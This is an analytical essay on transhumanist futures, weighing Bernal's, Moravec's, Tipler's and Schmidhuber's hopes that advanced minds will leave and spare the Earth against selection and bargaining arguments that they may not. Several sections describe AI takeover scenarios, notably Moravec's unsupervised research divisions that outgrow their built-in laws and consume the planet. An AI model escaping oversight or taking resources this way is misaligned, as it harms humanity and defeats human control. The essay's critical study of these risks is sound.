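# Scenarios in which advanced minds spare and repair the Earth, and the case against them

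## The hopeful picture, the competitive picture and the terms they use

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use science and technology to improve the human condition, even if the result is no longer human in the ordinary sense. Transhumanist writers call a being at the far end of that process a posthuman. In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes posthumans as beings with vastly greater capacities than people have now. The word covers both the altered descendants of humans and minds that humans build.

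Two further terms name kinds of advanced mind. An upload is a human mind copied into a computer and running there. In a draft FAQ entry, Bostrom (1998) described scanning the connections between a brain's cells, then using a computer to carry out the computations that the brain would have performed. A superintelligence is a mind much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, whether it began as a person or as a program.

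Some transhumanists expect such minds to be peaceful, to look after the Earth and to live elsewhere. This hopeful picture usually arrives as a single vision, but it contains four separate claims:

- Advanced minds will have no motive for war, because they will lack nothing that war could get them.
- They will want to protect the Earth, or to repair the damage people have done to it.
- They will leave it and live mostly in space.
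- This state of affairs will last.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Minds that are not in conflict with each other might still cover the planet in machinery. Minds that leave Earth might take its materials with them, or come back later for the rest. The claim about permanence is much broader than the others, since it covers every successor of the first advanced minds, wherever they go, for as long as anyone is around.

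Defenders of the competitive picture ask which minds will exist after a long time, and they think the answer depends little on what a typical advanced mind would like. Even if most posthumans practise restraint, meaning that they leave resources unused or territory untaken that they could have had, a few may be expanders, who turn whatever they can reach into more of themselves as fast as they can. The defenders argue that the expanders would in time hold nearly everything, and that whoever did not adopt their way of life would die out or shrink to nothing.

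Neither picture is a wish for the end of humanity, though critics have sometimes read transhumanism that way. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), Adam Kirsch pairs transhumanism with what he calls Anthropocene antihumanism, the view that the world would be better without people. The astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects the pairing in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review essay on Kirsch's book and one other. He defines a transhumanist broadly, as anyone who thinks that the human condition is not fixed and that reason and knowledge can improve it, and extinction would end all improvement. He adds that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones. Cells without a nucleus found more places to live after cells with a nucleus evolved, and birds diversified while mammals spread. The essay is a polemic, and its examples show only that replacement is not inevitable. They don't show what happens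 when old and new forms need the same things.

### Bernal's divided humanity

Most of the hopeful picture, and a fair part of the case against it, appeared in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), a short book by J. D. Bernal. Bernal, then a young British crystallographer, tried to work out where science would take the human species if nothing stopped it.

Bernal expected people to outgrow their bodies. In a sketch he offered as a fable, a person lives an ordinary life of 60 to 120 years, and then surgeons move the brain into a rigid cylinder with an artificial blood supply and connect its nerves to instruments and machines. Later the brains link up, and Bernal thought a linked group could outlive all its original members, because each member's memories would pass to the group before that member died. Eventually synthetic parts would replace the brain cells too, a process close to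 gradual uploading.

These beings would live in space. Bernal described hollow globes about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids and powered by sunlight. He argued for leaving the Earth partly because it catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. He also predicted that people would turn the stars into efficient heat engines rather than let their energy go to waste. The modern version of this idea is the Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who knew Bernal's book well. The historian Patrick McCray recounts in *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists* (2015) that Dyson assessed Bernal's forecasts in a 1972 lecture and concluded that they were largely on target.

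The Earth does fairly well in Bernal's scenario, but mostly by accident, and he gave the spacefarers no duty to restore it. Once chemists can make food, people need less farmland, and the planet could return to a much more natural state for the benefit of those who care about that.

Bernal thought the species might split, with scientists, technicians and like-minded people, perhaps a tenth of the population, changing themselves and moving out while the rest stayed as they were. He recognised that this would be difficult, because scientists feel they belong with everyone else and depend on the wider population for recruits and labour. But he expected these ties to weaken as research bodies grew rich and independent, and he suspected that scientists' curiosity might prove stronger than their humanity.

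Bernal thought plenty could help keep the peace between the two branches by satisfying the people who stay behind. With peace, comfort and freedom, they might be content to let the enthusiasts alter their bodies and fly away, and by the time they noticed how much had changed, it would be too late to interfere. He also imagined scientific rulers encouraging this contentment by using psychology to steer the masses into harmless occupations while everyone felt perfectly free.

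The new humanity has two other reasons to tolerate the old. The altered humans have space to expand into, so they don't need the Earth, and they are curious about its inhabitants. They would regard the old species with "a curious reverence" and might run the planet as a human zoo, managed so well that nobody inside would know they were in one.

Bernal wrote that if both types had to share one world, the better organized beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence, until the others no longer seriously inconvenienced them. This would not require hatred or poverty. In his account, the others are spared because the better organized beings have somewhere else to go, whereas the hopeful picture usually attributes this to contentment. Bernal also departs from that picture by putting peace before abundance. He said that permanent plenty "awaits the arrival of permanent peace".

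The advanced minds could also come into conflict with one another. Bernal asked whether the linked brains would merge into one intelligence or multiply into many that developed differently and clashed. The distances of space seemed to him to favour many, although better communication and a greater capacity for rational conduct might favour one. He did not expect wisdom to make these beings safe, because those who know more will also want more and dare more, and so will keep risking their own destruction.

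Bernal allowed that this might never happen. Good psychology might satisfy people's ordinary desires so fully that they would have no energy left for science, and humanity would settle into an endless round of eating, friendship, love and dancing. A popular revolt against machines could have a similar effect.

Bernal gave his general scheme "about an even chance" of coming true. He based this figure on no calculation, and he grew less sure of this part of the book. In a foreword dated November 1968, he wrote that the closing chapters, where the split and the zoo appear, needed the most alteration and lacked real predictive power. The chapters are still useful whether or not they are accurate, because they tie each piece of good behaviour to a condition, and readers can ask whether that condition would hold.

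### Ends, means and plenty

The claim that advanced minds will have no motive for war depends on post-scarcity, a condition in which everyone's material wants can be met at almost no cost. Bernal thought this was achievable, and he argued in his later book *The Social Function of Science* that science can end humanity's dependence on the material world, after which society faces only the limits it sets for itself.

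Whether plenty removes the motive for conflict depends on what the minds want. Philosophers distinguish final wants, for things valued for their own sake, from instrumental wants, for things valued as a means to something else. Someone who wants money to pay for a warm house wants the money and the house as means to warmth, and perhaps wants the warmth for itself. An instrumental want disappears when its purpose is met or a better means is found, while a final want lasts until something changes the mind that has it.

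Abundance therefore satisfies some minds but not others. A posthuman that wants energy in order to be comfortable needs only a modest supply. One that wants to understand as much of the universe as possible, or to bring about as many happy lives as possible, can always use more, and no level of wealth that leaves stars unused will satisfy it. With such minds included, "everyone's material wants" have no upper limit, and even entirely benevolent minds can end up in a dispute over who gets the next star.

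Intelligence can also turn from a means into an end. Bernal pointed out that human ancestors developed it to get food and other necessities in a difficult world, and suggested that their descendants might come "to live to think instead of thinking to live". On his account, satisfying hunger and lust may free a mind for thinking, which has no natural stopping point, rather than leave it at rest.

The same distinction applies to the Earth. A mind that values the living planet for its own sake has a reason to protect it even when doing so takes a lot of resources. Insofar as Bernal's spacefarers keep the old species for observation and experiment, they lose their reason when the observations are complete or when they find an easier way to get the same knowledge. The reverence he also mentions might last longer, but he does not say where it would come from.

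### Selection without genes or violence

The competitive picture rests on selection, the process by which variants that copy themselves or grow faster come to make up more of the total. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, they survive and reproduce at different rates, and these differences are heritable, so offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. The population evolves while these conditions hold.

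The list does not include genes. Lewontin noted that offspring can resemble their parents through culture just as well, so a colony that teaches its way of life to the colonies it founds passes on a heritable trait. A copy of an upload could resemble the original almost perfectly, because it starts out with the same memories and aims.

Natural selection also doesn't require violence or, more surprisingly, scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria with different division times in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty, then in ten hours the faster strain doubles thirty times and the slower one twenty times. Starting from equal numbers, the slower strain grows about a millionfold and no cell harms another, but the faster strain ends up outnumbering it by about a thousand to one.

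This example also shows that a group can thrive while its share of the total shrinks, although the competitive picture tends to conflate a shrinking share with extinction. A falling share implies extinction only if we also assume that the supply is limited and that the fast growers can take what the slow growers already hold. Bernal's safety valve, the room in space, works only while the supply is not limited.

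Which variant wins depends on the surroundings. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues in which RNA molecules copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. With a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled in one minute. By the same logic, expansion is an advantage only under some conditions, and somebody might be able to change them.

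It is less certain how far all this applies to civilizations. Lewontin's principles are general enough to apply to populations and whole communities, but he said in 1970 that biologists had almost no direct evidence of selection at levels other than the individual. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the importance of lineage-forming reproduction in evolution by natural selection*, argue against philosophers who think that selection can occur without parents and offspring. On their stricter view, a single civilization that only grows is not a standard case of natural selection, but one that founds daughter colonies could be.

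Bernal's globes fit even the strict version. Their colonists build new globes outside the old ones, and the new globes then become independent and develop differently according to their construction and the tendencies of their colonists. He expected the globes to "compete increasingly" for sunlight and for the asteroid material they need to grow, until this pressure, or the knowledge that the Sun would one day fail, drove some adventurous colony out of the solar system. So the earliest of these hopeful futures includes the whole mechanism of the competitive one.

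The usual proposal for ending this competition is a singleton, a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent rivals and solve its own coordination problems. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives as possible examples a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful friendly machine, and a moral code that everyone finds it worthwhile to enforce. A singleton could change which traits succeed, as the experimenters did with the RNA, and steer evolution away from outcomes nobody wants. It could also forbid the race for space that the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts among independent colonizers. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but warned that if it went bad, the whole civilization would too.

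Under his definition, a government of the whole Earth does not qualify if independent colonies exist within its reach. Bernal's globes are such colonies, and Bernal thought they would need no more government than a hotel. In the hopeful picture, departure is supposed to spare the planet, but unless those who leave remain under a common order, it makes it harder to set up the one arrangement that could keep the planet spared.

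## Moravec's robots: laws and taxes on Earth, competition in space

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined firm common rules on Earth and hardly any in the rest of the solar system. He developed this idea in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), and in essays and interviews over the same decade. He was cheerful about both stages of his scenario, in which machines first look after the Earth and later consume it.

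### Four generations of robots

Moravec began by estimating how much computing a brain does. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, he compared the retina with computer programs that find edges and motion in television pictures. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. The retina therefore does the work of about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 to get ten trillion instructions a second. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a personal computer to reach that level in about forty years. The factor of 10,000 is a guess, but at that rate of growth even a hundredfold error would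 move the date by only about thirteen years.

The software would come more gradually. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec described four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. The first, due between 2000 and 2010, would follow fixed programs and have "the personality of a washing machine". The second would learn from success and failure, the third would rehearse its actions in an internal simulation, and the fourth, due by 2040, would reason as well as a person. People could give a fourth-generation robot a goal as general as earning a living or making a smarter robot.

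The first deadline passed without a general-purpose household robot. But the rest of the scenario requires only machines that can do every job and design their own successors, whatever the date.

### Retirement for everyone

Such machines would put everyone out of work. People could live for a while by entertaining one another, but robots do not buy entertainment, so money would pile up in the automated industries. In what Moravec called the ridiculous extreme, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. He proposed taxing the companies, paying the money out as pensions, and lowering the retirement age until people retired at birth.

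The Earth benefits from this arrangement. Robots make things on demand and take them apart after use, big cities thin out, and people can live in ecological preserves if they like. Industry moves to cheaper sites, perhaps places people find too hot, too cold, too poisonous or too remote. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec suggested that production could leave the planet altogether, so that machines expand into the universe and humans keep "a nature preserve subsidized from space". The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a report on his second book, noted that humans might have the status of animals in the preserve, or of pets.

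Moravec thought that plenty makes for peace, but he applied the idea mainly to the pensioners. He thought crowding and stress set off the worst tribal behaviour, and that it would be hard to stir up hatred of minorities among people living in luxury. His models were Switzerland and the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers did much of the labour. He added that the only danger to the oil states' stability came from poorer, less contented neighbours. Iraq had invaded Kuwait three years before he published this. The pensioners in his scenario could face the same danger, from neighbours far more intelligent than they were.

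### What keeps the companies in line

By this stage, machines run whole companies, from the assembly line to the boardroom. Moravec wanted people to build good behaviour into these machines and keep checking it, because he did not expect intelligence alone to make them behave well.

Moravec based the built-in part on the design of the robots. A company's mind would have a powerful planner that worked out what to do, and much simpler modules that scored each possible outcome as good or bad. Lawmakers would write the scoring modules. Moravec compared the result to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, but he imagined something much longer, perhaps all of corporate law plus human rights and anti-monopoly rules. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat, though it might interpret the law creatively until people adjusted the wording.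 Police clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any that went rogue, and overgrown companies would have to split up.

The companies would also depend on human customers for nearly all their income. Ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much, so the companies would have to keep inventing things that people wanted. A company that failed to please them would go out of business, since the law lets a corporation own property but gives it no right to life.

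In Moravec's scenario, taxes would be the robots' largest expense, and only humans would vote on those taxes. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

These controls have weak points even on Earth. Communities that tax too heavily drive companies away, and poor countries can attract them by taxing them less. When Dike Blair asked about corporate greed in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec conceded that the plan would take some "human collusion", with international regulation to protect countries that could not protect themselves. Companies would also study their customers closely enough to steer them, which Moravec compared to adults redirecting toddlers. Those customers are also voters, so a company that can talk them into a holiday on Mars can probably talk them into lower corporate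 taxes. The built-in laws could forbid this, but the same voters have to keep those laws up to date.

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for Wired, the journalist and novelist Charles Platt told Moravec that the system seemed fundamentally unstable. Competing companies will look for loopholes, Platt said, and the police clauses are a second set of rules for when machines break the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people drafted the laws, and called drafting them the most important thing humanity would ever do.

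### Why the rules fade with distance

The rules that protect the Earth also require the most powerful minds to leave it. Moravec would let people improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to set up a homestead in space. He proposed this because transformed humans with no laws built into them might harm the planet, on purpose or by accident.

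Moravec's companies would need huge research projects to keep up with their competitors, but large or dangerous facilities on Earth would attract high taxes. They could do the research cheaply on an asteroid, where a small "seed" colony of robots could build almost anything from local rock and sunlight. Frank Tipler and Jürgen Schmidhuber expect machines to go to space of their own accord, but Moravec's companies would leave partly because of the tax that supports everybody on Earth.

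In space, the controls on robot companies weaken one by one. A division of a successful company still cares about the Earth, because it sends designs home and depends on its parent's sales. If the parent fails, the division can live on rock and sunlight without customers, and nobody is near enough to tax it. Its built-in laws remain, but they mostly concern humans, and it meets hardly any. It also keeps redesigning itself, and no voters check whether the laws survive each revision. Humans who emigrated to transform themselves never had such laws. Moravec called both groups "Exes", for ex-companies and ex-humans.

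Moravec expected the Exes to be fairly decent to one another. He thought fights would sometimes break out, but intelligent beings would usually compromise or merge. Reputation would matter a great deal among immortals who could remember how billions of others had behaved, and he saw no reason why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. This argument is sensible for beings who trade with each other, but it applies much less to pensioners on Earth, who have little that an Ex would want to buy. They would be safe only if Exes judged each other by how they treated the weak.

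Moravec also did not expect decency to prevail. He thought an Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten, and its matter and useful thoughts reused. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he repeated that each Ex might keep a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changed. Constitutions would still change occasionally, Exes with more effective ones would slowly become more numerous, and some of the others would die out. These are the conditions for selection that Lewontin described, applied to moral codes instead of genes. If protecting the Earth makes an Ex less competitive, selection works against that part of its constitution.

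### The bankrupt company

Moravec told Platt that the arrangement could end if a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised in space. The result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines compete, turn all the local material into more machines and use all the available sunlight. They rarely go to war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Instead they become smaller and cleverer. The region they occupy expands towards Earth, and eventually they want the planet too. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

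The machines in this story mostly avoid fighting each other because a fight between equals would harm both sides. They still take the Earth, because its inhabitants cannot do them enough harm to deter them.

An ordinary bankruptcy can start this process, because the rules on Earth are meant to let companies fail. Suppose a thousand companies have divisions in space, and each year one in a thousand goes bankrupt and abandons its division. That leaves one orphaned division a year on average, and an orphan that can copy itself may need to escape only once. A law that shut down every division along with its parent company would help, but it would have to work every time, and the ex-humans would still be in space. Hanson's model of the race for space deals with a frontier like this.

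In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec suggested that the police clauses could grow into a system for defending the whole planet. But he also wrote that the space frontier would develop faster than "Earth's tame economy", so the defenders would be falling behind from the start. They could hold out for long only under defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it, and he gave no reason to expect that.

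Moravec continued to describe a peaceful future after 1995, so he had not abandoned the idea behind his 1991 nature preserve. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he said that people could use their "founder's position" to keep the machines among them tame, and that these machines could give humanity a long and luxurious retirement. The peaceful and dangerous versions fit into one scenario because they apply to different places and times. The danger comes from machines whose laws nobody maintains, while the others spare the Earth because their laws are kept up and make them want to.

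### Pigs in cyberspace

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec argued that as the competing machines spread, less and less of their territory would remain undeveloped, so success would depend increasingly on making better use of what they already held. Idle rock would be a waste if it could be part of a computer. Eventually nearly all activity would be computation, and the inhabited universe would become what he called a cyberspace. Even an entity that stops taking new territory could therefore face pressure to convert every forest and mountain inside its borders.

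Uploads come under the same pressure. The inhabitants of this cyberspace earn their memory and computing time by selling what they produce, and those who earn too little shrink and disappear. A human mind that still needs a simulated body is clumsy and expensive to run compared with the AIs. It might drop the body to save money, then replace some of its mental processes with better programs bought from AIs. Moravec thought the resulting mind might be wonderful but could no longer be called human.

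Moravec offered some consolation, based on how much information matter can hold. He estimated that a human brain needs less than 10¹⁵ bits and allowed a thousand times as much for a body and its surroundings, which makes 10¹⁸ bits per person. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms of the solar system could hold 10³⁰ cities of a million people each. By the same figures, ten billion people and their surroundings would fit into about twenty tonnes of carbon.

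Moravec argued that with that much room, even a tiny interest in the past would be enough for powerful minds to replay all of human history many times. In an excerpt from a book in progress, which Blair published with his interview, the expanding cyberspace memorizes the old universe "as it consumes it", and whole biospheres carry on inside it, their inhabitants unaware that anything has happened. Moravec thought that people are almost certainly living in such a replay already.

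### Would a simulated Earth count?

The twenty tonnes would hold only a rough copy. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so at a hundred atoms per bit, a record with even one bit per atom would take the matter of a hundred Earths. Moravec told Platt that the machines would copy civilization down to the atomic level, which would require storage far finer than atoms. He thought this was possible because he took a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein to allow about a megabyte in the space and mass of a hydrogen atom. Without such technology, the machines would have to leave things out. Moravec joked that they could use data compression to remove "the redundant stuff that isn't important", and that might well include a beetle that no human ever saw.

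Whether people would survive in the copy depends on what makes someone the same person over time. *Mind Children* defends a view Moravec called pattern-identity, which holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and that the material doesn't matter. In *The Universal Robot*, he illustrated this with a robot surgeon who simulates a conscious patient's brain one layer at a time and removes each layer once the simulation matches it. The patient's train of thought never breaks, and by the end it is running in a computer. If pattern-identity is correct, people could survive the loss of the Earth inside an accurate simulation. On the rival view, which ties a person to a particular body, the machines would have killed everyone and replaced them with copies.

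Some critics of pattern-identity object that a scan makes only a copy. Moravec replied in *Dualism Through Reductionism* that people make this mistake because they associate a person with one irreplaceable piece of meat. A critic in The New Atlantis compared uploading to a voodoo priest imprisoning a soul in a doll. John Filiss, in *Uploading*, quoted Moravec's admission that the streamlined mind would no longer be human and added, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." Moravec's admission is consistent with the theory, under which a person survives only as long as their pattern lasts, because the streamlined mind has replaced its pattern piece by piece. But the theory gives little comfort in a world where competition rewards people for changing their patterns.

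The replays have the same problem. Moravec wrote in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that some would be historically accurate and others "artistically enhanced", depending on what the mind running them wanted. A replay that changes someone's life does not preserve that person's pattern. Replaying all of history many times would also repeat its plagues and massacres, which is hard to reconcile with looking after the people in it.

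Pattern-identity is also a theory about persons, and the Earth is not a person. People who value the planet for the experiences of the humans and animals on it could accept a full simulation as a continuation, provided that simulated creatures have experiences. Moravec would agree with them, since he held that a world is exactly as real as its conscious observers think it is, in a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*. People who value this particular forest, with its own history, would have lost it and would have only a very good record of it. The machines in the story do not seem to value the forest that way. They record the Earth because doing so takes few resources and they are curious about their origins, and they take it apart because they can use the matter. Like Bernal's spacefarers, they would have no reason to maintain the collection once they lost interest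 in it.

### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism simply expressed horror. Platt reported that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose had twice used the word "horrific" in an essay on Moravec's ideas. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) contrasted Moravec's writing about new forms of life with the many popular books of the time about vanishing species.

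When interviewers raised human extinction, Moravec usually disputed the word. He told Platt that robots would end humanity only in the sense that children end their parents' generation, and that they were much more likely than biological children to resurrect their ancestors. He similarly told Robot Books that the first robots would start with human values, skills and dreams. The comparison with children is weak, because parents do not usually die as a result of their children wanting the materials. And by his own account, selection starts to change the robots' values as soon as they are out of reach, so later robots, though descended from humans, may not care about anything that humans care about.

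Platt also asked about people who want no part of this. "They'll get used to it," Moravec said, adding that nobody would be forced, because people would choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot and then whether to upgrade it. That reasonably explains how robots would enter homes, but it doesn't cover the bankrupt company's machines, which would take the Earth from people who had never bought anything from them.

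Moravec's answer to calls for slowing down is harder to reconcile with the rest of his scenario. He told Robot Books that competition between individuals, companies and countries made it practically impossible to stop machine evolution, and that people would do better to steer it. But his protected Earth needs these competitors to agree on taxes, put the same laws into every company and exile anyone who exceeds the limits. He could say that steering is easier because everybody gets richer along the way and few people would have a reason to cheat. Some still would, such as the countries that attract companies with lower taxes. If competition is too strong for people to stop the machines, it may also be too strong for them to keep the rules that make the Earth safe.

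## Tipler and Schmidhuber: machines that leave because space has more of everything

Moravec relied on laws, taxes and paid exile to keep the most powerful machines away from the Earth. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, expects them to go without any of this. In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, he argues that people have no reason to fear AIs or uploads, which he calls human downloads and regards as basically the same organism as AIs. His argument has four steps:

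- The Sun will one day engulf the Earth, so any life that is to last must leave. Humans and other animals are not suited to living in space, but AIs and uploads are.
- Violence falls as technological civilization advances, because science depends on individuals exchanging ideas freely and peacefully.
- Human violence is left over from a tribal past. AIs will start out as individuals with the non-violent attitude of scientists, because without it they could not adapt to the extreme conditions of space.
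- Humans need only a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs have the whole universe to expand into. The two have nothing to fight about, and the AIs will leave the Earth and "never look back".

In Tipler's scenario, any human who wants to join the AIs can upload. When the Sun is about to expand, everyone who still wants to live will have to upload, and they will download the biosphere too. The outcome is therefore roughly the same as Moravec's, with a record replacing the Earth, although in Tipler's version the Sun destroys the original.

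The Sun gives anyone on Earth a reason to leave within the next few billion years, but that doesn't affect how they treat the planet before then. Tipler says AIs will colonize the Moon and Mars, "or perhaps, take the planets apart". He does not explain why machines that would take Mars apart would spare Earth.

He compares the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated. He calls the valley a terrible desert, says almost all of us left, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. Millions of people live there today, and some descendants of those who left did go back. In the late nineteenth century, European states divided East Africa among themselves, although they already controlled much of the rest of the world.

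### Schmidhuber on resources, ants and survivors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories helped develop modern deep learning, makes a simpler case for departure. In a talk reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted that AIs would notice, as people did long ago, that most resources are in space, not in the thin film of the biosphere. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and almost all the rest escapes into space. He expects an AI civilization to set its own goals and spread across the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, travelling by radio at the speed of light.

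A year earlier, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he had predicted a slower expansion, with trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and a colonized galaxy a few million years later. The longer estimate is easier to defend, because a mind can travel by radio only to a place that already has a receiver. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so machines moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need a million years just to deliver the receivers.

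Schmidhuber also expects AIs to find humans rather dull. In BCG's interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that frogs are mostly interested in other frogs, and that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He also said that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants, and that there are still a great many ants. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said AIs would be fascinated by life at first, but thought they would lose interest once they understood it.

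The machines' indifference would give humans little protection, since a builder can pour concrete over an ants' nest without having anything against ants. Ants survive as a group because they live in many places where nobody is building, whereas humans, on Tipler's account, can live in only one.

Schmidhuber has also given a reason to doubt that AIs would stay indifferent. In an email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that attempts to ensure that all AIs are friendly "seem doomed", because once somebody publishes a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their AIs many different goals. The laws of physics and the available resources will then determine which goals help AIs multiply and dominate the others, and the survivors will define in hindsight which values were good. Moravec expected the same selection among his Exes, and it could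 favor AIs that want to use the nearest available matter.

In *Wisdom at the Brink* (2018), the historian Michael Bess imagines an android called Tóngzhì that redesigns itself into a superintelligence inclined to coexist peacefully with the rest of the planet. It spreads until it seems about to merge with the biosphere. Bess calls this only one possible plot, and suggests that such a machine may be more likely to ignore people, the way people ignore the bacteria in their gut.

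### Has violence declined?

Tipler overstates the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim when he says Pinker has established that violence decreases as technological civilization advances. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a 2012 reply to the statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb, Pinker described his book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* as covering six historical declines: in tribal raiding, personal crime, practices such as slavery and execution by torture, everyday cruelty, war between great powers and developed states, and, more tentatively, civil war and terrorism. He said that these declines are not a single phenomenon and might have no common cause.

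The dispute is mostly about the Long Peace, the period since 1945 in which great powers and developed states have almost stopped fighting each other. Pinker also wrote that territorial conquest has nearly vanished and that developed states no longer discuss war with one another as a real possibility. States conscript fewer people, he added, keep them for less time and spend a smaller share of their income on their armed forces. In *Response to the Book Review Symposium*, he defended a comparison over a much longer period between societies with a state and the more violent ones without. His figure for the share of people killed in war, 0.7 percent, counts only direct battle deaths, but he argued that tripling or quadrupling it to include famine and disease would barely narrow the gap.

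Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tested the claim about war with a list of 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. A few enormous wars dominate the total, and the Second World War alone accounts for about 73 million deaths. This makes the average of past wars a poor guide to the next one, because the worst war so far is probably not the worst possible. Cirillo and Taleb set an upper limit of 7.2 billion deaths, the world's population, and fitted a curve to the largest conflicts after adjusting for population growth. The curve gave an average of about 37 million deaths for these conflicts, twice the recorded average of 18 million.

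They also found that wars killing at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, so they considered sixty years without one far too short to show a decline. If such wars happen at random at that rate, the chance of none in any given sixty years is about 52 percent. Adjusting for population shortens the average gap to 35 years and lowers the chance to about 18 percent, which is still too high to rule out luck. They found that the timing of large conflicts since 1500 is consistent with wars breaking out at random at a constant rate.

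Taleb later argued, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, that the drop after 1945 is an illusion. Counting from just after an extreme event makes the following years look calm. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo repeated that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

Pinker had answered an earlier version of this objection in his 2012 reply. He agreed that the Long Peace might be luck, but argued that changes in conquest, conscription and planning, which a count of deaths leaves out, make that less likely. He also separated the chance of war from the damage it could do. War may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war became more destructive, and then it makes little sense to ask whether the world is safer overall. The economist Michael Spagat pointed out in a lecture that Cirillo and Taleb dealt only with war, so much of Pinker's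 book would stand even if war had not declined.

The statistics also can't show that nothing has changed. If huge wars are so rare that sixty quiet years prove little, a real fall in the risk would be just as hard to detect. Cirillo and Taleb accept this in the body of their paper, writing that the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence". Pinker's case is fairly strong for relations between rich states since 1945, but nobody has shown that the risk of a catastrophic war has fallen.

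Tipler needs a law that connects science with peace and also applies to new kinds of minds. Pinker's history doesn't supply one, since he says that great-power wars became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945, while modern science was developing. Scientists do need to exchange ideas peacefully with their colleagues, but the scientists of the Manhattan Project did so to build the atomic bomb.

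The claim that AIs will have no tribes is also doubtful. Tipler counts uploads as basically the same organism as AIs, but uploads begin as people and would bring their tribal past with them. An AI that makes a million copies of itself has a million relatives with the same aims, and they could form a more united tribe than any in human history. If Schmidhuber is right that AIs will mostly care about their own kind, such a group is more likely to be loyal to its members and indifferent to outsiders.

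### Why a bigger prize does not prevent war

Even minds without tribal feelings might fight. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever go to war when they could avoid its losses by agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 in the war whoever wins. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war. B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both therefore do better than fighting if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width equals the two sides' combined losses from the war.

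The result requires that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize in any proportion, but the prize doesn't have to be large. Two rational sides with very little could still split what they have, so scarcity alone does not explain why they fight, and abundance would not necessarily make them stop.

A larger prize can make agreement harder, because Fearon's model measures each side's losses from war relative to what it stands to gain. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable and a war would do the same damage as before, each side's relative loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the bargaining range shrinks to shares between 0.59 and 0.61. If war would instead destroy a fixed fraction of the prize, the width of the range doesn't change.

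The narrow range matters when the two sides disagree about their strength. Suppose B believes A's chance of winning is 0.55, while A knows it is 0.6. With the smaller prize, B will concede up to 0.65 of it and A will accept as little as 0.5, so they can settle. With the larger prize, B will concede at most 0.56 and A will accept no less than 0.59, so they fight, although neither has become greedier or angrier.

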